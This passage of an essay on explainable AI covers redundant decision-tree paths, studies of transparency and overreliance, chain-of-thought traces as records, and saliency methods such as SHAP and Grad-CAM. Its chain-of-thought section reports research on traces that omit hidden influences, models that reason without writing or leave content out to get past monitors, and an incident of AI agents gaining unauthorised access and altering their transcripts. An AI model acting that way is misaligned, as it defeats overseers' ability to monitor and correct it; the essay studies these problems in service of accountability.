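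In the worst case, nearly the whole path is unnecessary. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of 20 warning signs. A tree has to test the signs one after another, so an applicant who has only the last sign gets a path with 20 entries, 19 of which are for signs the applicant doesn't have. Izza and colleagues show that this happens whatever order the tree uses, so the ratio of a path's length to that of a sufficient reason can be as large as the number of features. Pruning the tree doesn't solve the problem. The 2020 paper gives a similar example in which two entries are enough but the path includes every feature, and removing any test would make the tree less accurate.

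Trees learned from real data have the same problem, usually in a milder form. In 2020 Izza and colleagues trained trees on a wide range of public datasets with two tools, Interpretable AI and ITI. They limited Interpretable AI, a package designed to produce readable trees, to a depth of six. ITI, an older tool, produced deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. For a lending dataset, the figures were 73% and 69%. Removing the redundancy took well under a second per tree on average.

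The 2022 paper also examines trees published by others. All 24 examples it took from textbooks, surveys and similar works had at least one redundant path. In trees from "optimal sparse" methods, which look for small trees that are still accurate, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One path through a deep tree trained on thyroid data had a length of 40, although five or six features were enough to guarantee the output.

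Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too harsh for shallow trees. In the trees limited to a depth of six, a redundant path typically had only one or two unnecessary entries, which add little reading. But a reader can't tell which entries are unnecessary without checking the rest of the tree, and may act on the wrong one. The lender could do this check for Ana almost instantly, but then it would no longer be giving her a raw record.

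### Do people notice mistakes when they can see the whole formula?

A record can be hard to use even if it contains nothing unnecessary. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider easy to interpret, and to predict how small changes to the input would affect those outputs. The participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations in the calculation rose.

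Being able to reproduce a model's answer is also different from noticing that the answer is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a simple scoring formula that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the formula's weights and others saw a black box. The researchers chose the weights and apartments to make nearly all the predictions the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how they had presented the model.

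In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. The stranger one had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price of $1.5 million.

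People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The weight for bathrooms caused the model to misprice the three-bathroom apartment, but people who could see the weights stayed closer to the mistaken price than people who saw a black box. Those with the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

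The later experiments varied the procedure:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | The original procedure | Worse on the stranger apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse on the stranger apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
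| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. This would explain why the effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people had already looked at each apartment without the model, and why a short message about an "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms removed it in the fourth. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers couldn't test it directly because they didn't record what people looked at or how they reasoned.

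The second experiment is a close replication by the same team. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested a related question with a different design. People predicted demand for bikes, and some could adjust the model's predictions. Participants who saw how the model worked made slightly smaller errors on average (108.75 against 115.90), but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the apartment result, which concerned the rare cases where a model is badly wrong, because an average over many predictions can hide those cases.

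These two results may not apply to professionals. The apartment experiments used laypeople, short sessions and one simple type of model, and an experienced valuer might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. But the experiments are good evidence that people won't necessarily find a mistake just because the record contains it. The warning worked by directing attention to the relevant part of the case, and someone had to choose that part. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found a similar effect when people solved mazes with an AI's help. The more prominently an explanation showed that the AI's route went through a wall, the less people relied on the wrong answer.

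### Accounts and synapses

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects more generally to complete records. At a conference in Tallinn in 2019, the physicist Steve Hsu argued that a deep explanation of a neural network is impossible because nobody knows what every weight does. Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, replies that such an explanation would be useless anyway. An auditor can investigate a bank through its accounts without a map of its employees' synapses. Similarly, people can set a table without worrying whether its molecules will hold together. In Bryson's view, a list of weights describes a system at the wrong level for regulating or even programming it.

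The objection to unreadable detail does not rule out keeping records. Bryson thinks that, instead of the accounts, every company that sells software should keep a record of what people did when they built, released and operated the system, since the law can hold only people accountable. Bryson also recommends logging the inputs and decisions of most commercial AI systems, as aircraft do with their flight recorders. A robot should regularly overwrite its log, which may contain personal data about bystanders, but a lender might keep its log securely for some years.

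It is a strong objection to giving Ana a printout of weights. The EU's highest court has likewise ruled that listing every step of an automated decision is not enough to explain it to the person affected. But it is a weaker objection to keeping the weights, because people can later use a record to answer questions nobody had thought of when the decision was made. A bank's accounts are useful for the same reason. They contain thousands of transactions that nobody will ever look at, but the bank can't know in advance which ones an auditor will ask about.

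The comparison with synapses is also imperfect because an auditor can restore a model to an earlier state but can't do the same with an employee's brain. With a stored copy of the model and the original application, the auditor can rerun a loan decision from two years ago with one number changed, without understanding the model's weights. Making this possible is one purpose of the logging duties that some laws impose.

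Suppose the lender discovers two years later that its data supplier had counted payments as missed when they were only a day late. It needs to know which refusals to reverse. The letters it sent are little help, because the lender can't tell from "you missed two payments" whether the applicant would otherwise have got the loan. If it kept the application forms and the model, it can correct the numbers and run every case again. An applicant with an income of 40 and no other problem would now be approved. Ana would still be refused because of her income and debt, but the lender could not have learned that from her path alone.

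## Written reasoning of language models as a record and as an explanation

Many language models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. A lender that used such a model instead of a decision tree could add the trace to each application's file. For Ana, it might read: "Income is 25, below 30, and debt is 12, above 10. That is enough to refuse. There are also two missed payments, which would be enough alone."

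This text may not be a raw record of the decision, although it resembles one because nobody has edited it and the model wrote it before giving its answer. It also contains both sufficient reasons for the refusal, which Ana's path through the tree did not.

Traces began as a way to get better answers. Researchers found that models did better on hard problems when the prompt included worked solutions to similar ones (Felder, Miller and colleagues, *RETRACE*, 2025). Developers later trained models to reason step by step by default. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this training rewards the final answer and doesn't directly supervise the reasoning. A trace may therefore contain things that developers have trained the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

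### Raw text, but not the raw computation

A language model's network runs once for each token (a word or part of a word), and the surrounding software picks the token. The reasoning trace lists these tokens but none of the activations that led to them, some of which the network reuses in later steps.

The trace can still affect the answer, because the network takes its own earlier words as input. If it has written "debt is 12, above 10", it can use that result later without computing it again, much as people use paper for long multiplication. But the network may also arrive at an answer before it writes anything, and then produce reasoning that fits that answer.

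Three language models could write the same trace for Ana but refuse her for different reasons. The first relies on the written steps. In the second, the refusal was already fixed as the model processed the form, and it would have refused her whatever it wrote next. The third refuses her because of her postcode, which doesn't appear in the trace. Nobody could tell these models apart by reading the text, so we have to intervene and see what changes, as with the lender's network.

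### What reaches the reader

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four layers between a model's computation and its audience:

| Layer | What it contains | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Activations and the causal paths through them | Billions of numbers |
| Raw trace | Every token the model writes before its answer | The full reasoning, including any doubts and false starts |
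| Processed trace | A summary or filtered version | "Checked income, debt and payment history" |
| User-facing explanation | The text in a letter or on a screen | "You missed two payments" |

Each step down the table can lose or distort information. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may drop the model's hesitations and corrections, making its reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose Ana's raw trace included "the income field is hard to read and could be 35, but I'll assume 25". A summary could easily omit that sentence, though it might be the most useful one in the file for contesting the decision.

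Most users of the best-known commercial models see only a summary. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, recorded what seven providers showed in March 2026, both in their apps and through the interfaces (APIs) that developers use:

| Provider | Example | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
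| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Summary | Raw trace (doubtful) |
| xAI | Grok 3 and 4 | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Qwen | Qwen3 and 3.5 | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Mistral | Magistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |

The entry for Anthropic's API is doubtful because the company's documentation for its Claude 4 models described the text the API returned as a summary. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, and providers can change what they show at any time. To be sure of keeping every token, a lender can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

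Providers may summarise a model's reasoning to spare users too much information and to limit leaks of sensitive reasoning, according to Chen and colleagues. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that this is more than a technical choice, because it also determines whether outside auditors can examine a deployed model's reasoning.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether traces leave out causes by introducing one themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

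*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this test well known. In one version, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples was always (A). Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned them. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

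Li and colleagues ran a newer version on 398 multiple-choice questions with DeepSeek-14B, a fairly small model. One question asked what Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem were evidence of. The model correctly chose pilgrimages, but when the prompt added that a "Stanford professor" favoured the rebuilding of trade routes, it switched to that answer. It gave the supposed expert's wrong answer to 112 of the questions, including 48 it had answered correctly without the hint. In the cases the researchers selected for closer study, 73% of the traces mentioned the expert.

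That is a much higher rate than in 2025, but the models, hints and selection of cases all differed, so it doesn't show that traces have become more faithful. A mention is also weaker evidence about a trace's faithfulness than an omission. A trace that leaves out a hint that changed the answer is missing a cause, but one that includes the hint may still misrepresent its effect, for example by presenting the professor's view as if it only confirmed a conclusion the model had already reached.

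Li and colleagues tried to settle this by running seven activation-patching tests to find where inside the model the hint took effect, but no location they found held up. The effect may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to locate it. Either way, they concluded that a university using this model could not present its traces to students as accounts of how it reached its answers.

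### Changing the trace

Researchers can plant hints to test whether something is missing from the trace. To test whether the answer depends on what the trace contains, they can cut the trace short or alter a step and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 and found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

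Suppose a language model approves the comparison applicant after writing "no missed payments". We change this to "two missed payments" and let the model continue from there. If it now refuses the applicant, the written step affects the decision. If it still approves, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not use its written reasoning, or it may have corrected the altered step using the form.

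Ana's case would be less informative. If we changed "two missed payments" to "one" in the trace, the model should still refuse her because of her income and debt. A researcher who tried only this edit might wrongly conclude that the written reasoning had no effect. When a decision is overdetermined, editing a trace therefore has the same problem as editing an application form.

We can also resample. We have the model continue the trace many times from just before a sentence, and many times from just after it. If refusals are much more common in the second set, the sentence made a refusal more likely. The model writes all the text itself, so we don't have to insert a mistake it would never have made. However, testing each sentence takes many runs.

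Even when a model can't reach its answer without the trace, the trace may omit what a reader needs to know. Some researchers had suggested that monitoring fails mainly when the trace rationalises an answer the model has already computed, and that people could monitor a trace the model needed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested this with interventions on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and found failures at all three levels of necessity it distinguished. Such a failure could occur if a lender's model needed to write down a long calculation of Ana's monthly repayments, but her postcode influenced the result without appearing in the text.

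### A faithful trace and a useful one

A monitor is a person or, more often, another AI system that watches a model for mistakes and misconduct. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Li and colleagues argue that monitorability is separate from faithfulness and needs its own evidence.

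A study of hints shows that a monitor can succeed without a faithful trace. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, was given the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. It correctly identified whether the hint had swayed the model in all 22 test cases, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. The monitor didn't need the trace, so its success is not evidence that the trace was accurate.

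The opposite can happen too. In another study, Li and colleagues asked models whether code contained security flaws. They found modest evidence that DeepSeek-14B's written reasoning corresponded to something inside the model. Suppressing an internal pattern linked to the step "this code has a flaw" changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns did so in 5 to 11. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

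The jury of models gave the right grade only 42% of the time, even though it saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. Calling every answer correct would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a coherent account of a memory error that could not occur. Human experts with the same materials agreed with one another moderately well, so the problem was the jury's competence. Stronger models would presumably do better, as Li and colleagues accept.

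*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly affected the two properties differently. Developers often do this because long traces are slow and expensive. After the training, the traces were mostly less helpful for predicting how a model would answer related questions, which was the paper's measure of faithfulness and is close to Woodward's what-if test. But they remained about as likely to reveal that something had influenced the answer. The shorter traces might therefore be enough for a regulator looking for signs that postcodes affect decisions, but they would be less useful to Ana, who wants to know what would happen if she applied again with less debt.

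### Newer models can write down less

Until recently, reasoning traces were more trustworthy because language models had to work through hard problems in writing and had little control over what they wrote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, treated the lack of control as reassuring.

Both limitations are weakening. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were declining. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article about the findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures for mathematics. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student good at mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had solved only problems that would take such a student about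 6 minutes.

AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers explicitly told them to, though they struggled to do so throughout very long traces. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulated tests, newer models were also more likely to get past monitors that saw only their actions.

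The result in mathematics is probably the more important one for anyone who treats a trace as a record. If a model can't do a calculation without writing it down, a trace without the calculation is good evidence that the model didn't do it. That inference gets weaker as models do more work without writing it out. The lender's rule has three comparisons, which a current model can easily make without writing anything.

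OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that models better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain designs. Later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, can increase a model's control over its trace. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks every leading developer to publish the same measurements.

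These designs may include looped models, which run the same layers several times before writing the next token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies whether more loops make traces less informative, and mentions that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Draganover cites press reports that Astra is a looped model.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to write traces that retain as much information as possible about its output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose traces had deteriorated, and it also helped with models whose traces had not deteriorated. However, a trace can be informative about the output without being faithful. A model could learn to write reasoning that lets a reader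 predict every refusal, even though the refusals depend on something else.

Traces matter most when someone has to find out afterwards what an AI system did. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that AI systems must not become harder to scrutinise as they become more capable. They open with incidents from 2026, including one in which AI agents at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

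*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence in that case. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and on a message board. They could not query the main model, so they could not rerun its decisions as an auditor could rerun the lender's. METR also found that the agents had altered parts of a small share of the transcripts. Henry objects that nobody seems to have examined the model's internal activity, although he accepts that the tools for this are immature.

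The case also supports keeping and reading traces. OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time. A trace can thus be valuable evidence of what a model was doing, even if it is an unreliable record of how the model did it.

### Can people follow a long trace?

Even a perfectly faithful trace may be too long to read. Felder and colleagues cite a small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens per mathematical question. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, who complained of repetition, missing summaries, and corrections that made it hard to connect conclusions to their premises.

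Felder and colleagues built a system, ReTrace, to make traces easier to follow. A second language model divides the trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarises each one. Readers see the phases either as blocks or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people, from technical and other fields, each studied three traces by DeepSeek-R1, one in each format:

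| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median quality of readers' summaries of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median workload score (lower is easier) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Readers who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
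| Readers who judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 | 17 | 16 |

One participant compared the raw text to "a book without chapters", and all but one of the participants preferred a structured view. Participants were surprised by how much of the reasoning consisted of checking, which made up 88% of the steps in one trace. They estimated this share better with the structured views, but this means little because those views displayed it. No participant worked significantly faster with the structured views.

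The structured views did not help people judge whether the answer was right, but an improvement would have been hard to detect because the problems were easy enough for readers to solve themselves. One problem was to find how many clips someone had sold in two months, given 48 in the first and half as many in the second. A harder test would use problems that readers could not solve without the trace, including some that the model got wrong.

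Felder and colleagues do not claim that the traces match the model's computation. ReTrace helps people understand what a model wrote, even if that text is a misleading account of how the model reached its decision.

### Explanations after the fact

People can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1, which did not match how it had added the numbers, was an explanation of this kind. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these texts are never really explanations of the output:

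1. An explanation of how a model produced an output has to draw on facts about that process, such as the weights, activations or training data involved.
2. When someone asks a model to explain its output, the model simply runs again and produces more text.
3. It has no access to those facts when it does so.
4. So the text cannot reflect the process that produced the output, accurately or otherwise.

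Sarkar calls chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. His example is the New York lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Sarkar wants chatbots to state that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then to offer arguments for and against what they wrote.

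The third premise is too strong. A language model keeps some of the activations it computed while producing its earlier words and uses them as it continues, so it has access to some information about how it produced those words. Whether it uses that information to explain itself has to be tested experimentally, and the addition case shows that it sometimes doesn't.

A model's explanation can also be accurate without any introspection. If it tells Ana "your missed payments were enough for a refusal", the lender can test this by changing the other numbers on her form. If the model keeps refusing her, the statement is a well-supported causal explanation. So Sarkar has a good argument against taking self-explanations on trust, but it doesn't show that they can never be right.

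Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, share Sarkar's doubts and add that the usual tests of faithfulness are unreliable for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model that relies on what it learned in training may keep its answer after researchers delete the relevant words. These problems are reasons to repeat each test many times and compare the results with the effects of irrelevant changes to the prompt, rather than to give up testing.

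They propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by whether the explanations help people make informed decisions and act effectively. They would keep faithfulness as a criterion, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

That seems wrong about one of their own examples, in which a model lists the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the choice to a doctor. The doctor can check each item against medical knowledge and the patient's records. The list need not match the model's computation, as long as the doctor checks it and isn't just persuaded by fluent prose. Sarkar would also approve of this use, since the doctor treats the text as an argument to examine.

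Herrewijnen and colleagues also hope that self-explanations will help people understand and contest automated decisions, and their warning is right for this use. Unlike a list of symptoms, which describes the patient, an explanation of a refusal describes the model, and Ana has no independent way to check it. If the text gives her debt as the reason when her missed payments led to the refusal, she may pay off 2,000 and be refused again.

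## Saliency explanations: what the scores measure

The lender could give Ana a numerical score for each item on her form instead of reasons in words. The many ways to calculate these scores don't all measure the same thing. Some common methods give every item a score of zero, while others attribute most of the refusal to her missed payments.

### Gradients and heatmaps

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output S changes as one input xᵢ changes:

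score of xᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

If a model's output is 0.5 × debt − 0.2 × income, the gradient is 0.5 for debt and −0.2 for income, which are the model's weights. For an image classifier, S is the score for one label, such as "dog". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) explains that software can find the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. The software then draws a map in which brighter pixels have larger gradients.

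A gradient answers a question about a tiny change. All three of Ana's gradients are zero, since an extra penny of income or debt would not alter the refusal. A gradient can also be close to zero for an important feature if the output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients along a straight line to the real input:

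score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, which gives sharper saliency maps. Chaszczewicz notes that the methods' inventors judged the maps by eye.

Grad-CAM produces the coloured heatmaps common in medical imaging. It uses a late layer of the network, which represents the image as a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map Aᵏ has high values where the network has found a particular pattern. The method has four steps:

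1. For each feature map, average the gradient of the label's score over the map's Z positions: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
2. Multiply each feature map by its αₖ and add the results together.
3. Replace negative totals with zero: heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Stretch the heatmap over the image.

The heatmap shows where the network found patterns that raise the score for this label, but not what the patterns were. A red patch over a dog's neck could come from fur or a collar. The heatmap's grid is often only 7 by 7, so in an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

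### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP can score features without looking inside the model. They run it on altered versions of the input, so they need a substitute for each value they take away. For Ana, we can use the values of the comparison applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 5 and no missed payments. There are eight ways to mix the two applications:

| Values taken from Ana | Output |
|---|---|
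| None | Approve |
| Income | Approve |
| Debt | Approve |
| Missed payments | Refuse |
| Income and debt | Refuse |
| Income and missed payments | Refuse |
| Debt and missed payments | Refuse |
| All three | Refuse |

LIME fits a simple scoring formula to outputs like these and uses its weights as the scores. Let zᵢ be 1 if a mixture has Ana's value for feature i and 0 if it has the other applicant's. LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

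Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)² + a penalty for complexity

where the first sum runs over the mixtures, f(z) is the model's output (1 for a refusal), and π(z) gives more influence to mixtures that resemble the original. If we count all eight mixtures equally and leave out the penalty, missed payments get 3/4, and income and debt get 1/4 each. The fitted formula then gives Ana's own application 1.25 instead of 1, because no such formula matches the lender's rule exactly. LIME therefore describes the best simple imitation of the model around one case. What counts as "around" is a choice. If we tried only small alterations that the lender would also refuse, every score would be zero.

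SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. We start with the comparison applicant and switch the features to Ana's values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for whatever change in the output its own switch produces. There are six possible orders:

| Order of switching | Switch that brings the refusal |
|---|---|
| Missed payments, income, debt | Missed payments |
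| Missed payments, debt, income | Missed payments |
| Income, missed payments, debt | Missed payments |
| Income, debt, missed payments | Debt |
| Debt, missed payments, income | Missed payments |
| Debt, income, missed payments | Income |

The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all the orders. Missed payments bring the refusal in four of the six, so their value is 2/3, and income and debt have 1/6 each. In general, with n features,

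φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have Ana's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With many features there are too many sets to try, so software estimates the sum from a sample.

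Shapley values have a mathematical justification that most other scores lack. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) relies on the classical result that only one way of dividing the credit meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total credit, features that play identical roles must get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output must get zero, and when two models are added together, each feature's scores must add up too.

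### What Ana can learn from her scores

| Score | Missed payments | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output when we replace only this value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, with all mixtures counted equally | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The second row is zero because Ana's refusal is overdetermined, so no single replacement reverses it. Such cases can make tests of saliency methods misleading. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define a feature's true importance as the change in output when they alter only that feature. They test nine methods against this standard and find "significant limitations". The standard is sensible when each feature affects the output on its own. For Ana, though, it implies that nothing on her form mattered, so a method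 would score worse for assigning any importance to her missed payments.

The Shapley values are more informative. Ana can learn from them that all three items can contribute to a refusal and that her missed payments do so in the most orders. But she can't learn that she has to change two things, that her income and debt matter only as a pair, or where any of the cut-offs are. The 2/3 is not a probability, and it doesn't mean catching up on her payments would solve two thirds of her problem.

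The same scores can go with opposite advice. Suppose a second lender refuses people only if they have two or more missed payments and either an income below 30 or a debt above 10. It also refuses Ana and approves the comparison applicant, and her Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. One fewer missed payment would get her the loan from this lender but wouldn't change the original lender's decision.

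So a score can come entirely from interventions and still not identify a cause. We calculated Ana's Shapley values by setting inputs and observing the output, which is how we would test a causal claim. The eight outputs show which combinations of changes would get her the loan, but we lose that information when we average them into three scores.

### Baselines and correlated features

The baseline plays the same role as the contrast in a why-question. If the baseline is an approved applicant with an income of 40, no missed payments and the same debt as Ana, then her missed payments and income each score 1/2 and her debt scores zero, in line with Lipton's test. The zero doesn't mean that her debt is acceptable.

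SHAP usually averages over many baseline cases from the training data, so the scores explain how an applicant differs from a typical one. Images have no obvious baseline. If the baseline is a black image, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on it, because the pixel's difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, is zero.

When features are correlated, the scores also depend on how we fill in missing values. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with two or more missed payments and ignores the rest of the form, including a question about overdrafts. Half of its past applicants had both missed payments and an overdraft, and half had neither. For a new applicant who has both, the Shapley values are:

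| Source of the missing values | Missed payments | Overdraft |
|---|---|---|
| Any past applicant | 1/2 | 0 |
| Past applicants who match on the values we know | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With matching, the overdraft gets half the credit even though the model ignores it, because anyone who knew about the overdraft could have predicted the refusal. Without matching, the scores describe the model correctly, but we have to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as missed payments without an overdraft, and it may behave oddly on them.

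A feature can also get a high score when it carries no information about the outcome on its own. Suppose a model estimates people's body weight from a scale reading and the weight of their clothes. The clothes' weight may reveal nothing about the body, but the model has to subtract it from the scale reading. *cc-Shapley* (2026) calls such features suppressor variables, because they help a model remove noise from other features. The high score correctly describes how the model works, but a scientist would be wrong to treat it as a finding about bodies.

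Correlation can also make scores unstable. If two features carry similar information, a model can rely on either, and chance in training may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets in *The Attribution Impossibility* and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of them. They describe a credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income trade places as the top factor when the lender retrains it. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This gives steadier rankings, but the average doesn't describe the specific model a lender used to refuse an applicant.

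### Would an untrained network produce the same map?

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

The model randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, and redraws the saliency map after each step. By the end, the network has lost everything it had learned, so a map that explains its learned behaviour should have changed greatly.

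The data randomisation test compares the saliency maps of two networks, one trained on images with the correct labels and the other on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network could only memorise its labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

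Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's output by a Grad-CAM heatmap. In the model randomisation test, the maps from these two methods hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but the outline of a bird in the image remained visible after several layers had been randomised. This happens because the method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the input image can remain visible even when the gradients are noise.

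Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looks very similar to some saliency maps. People looking at a classifier's saliency map of a bird may see the bird's outline and assume that the classifier used it, even though an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

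Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task had confounded the model randomisation test. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image. An untrained network may respond to it too, so a correct map could look the same before and after training. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on something more specific. In one, each image combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from Guided Backpropagation did change with training and highlighted the object that determined the label.

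The reply shows that Guided Backpropagation can be sensitive to the model. But the maps that failed the test are still no evidence of what a trained network learned, because they would look the same for an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but doubt that it can rank methods, since both methods they tried passed on the new tasks. Chaszczewicz sensibly concludes that we have to judge a method together with the model and the task.

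### An impossibility theorem

The two lenders who gave Ana the same scores are an example of a general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem about every method that is both complete and linear:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
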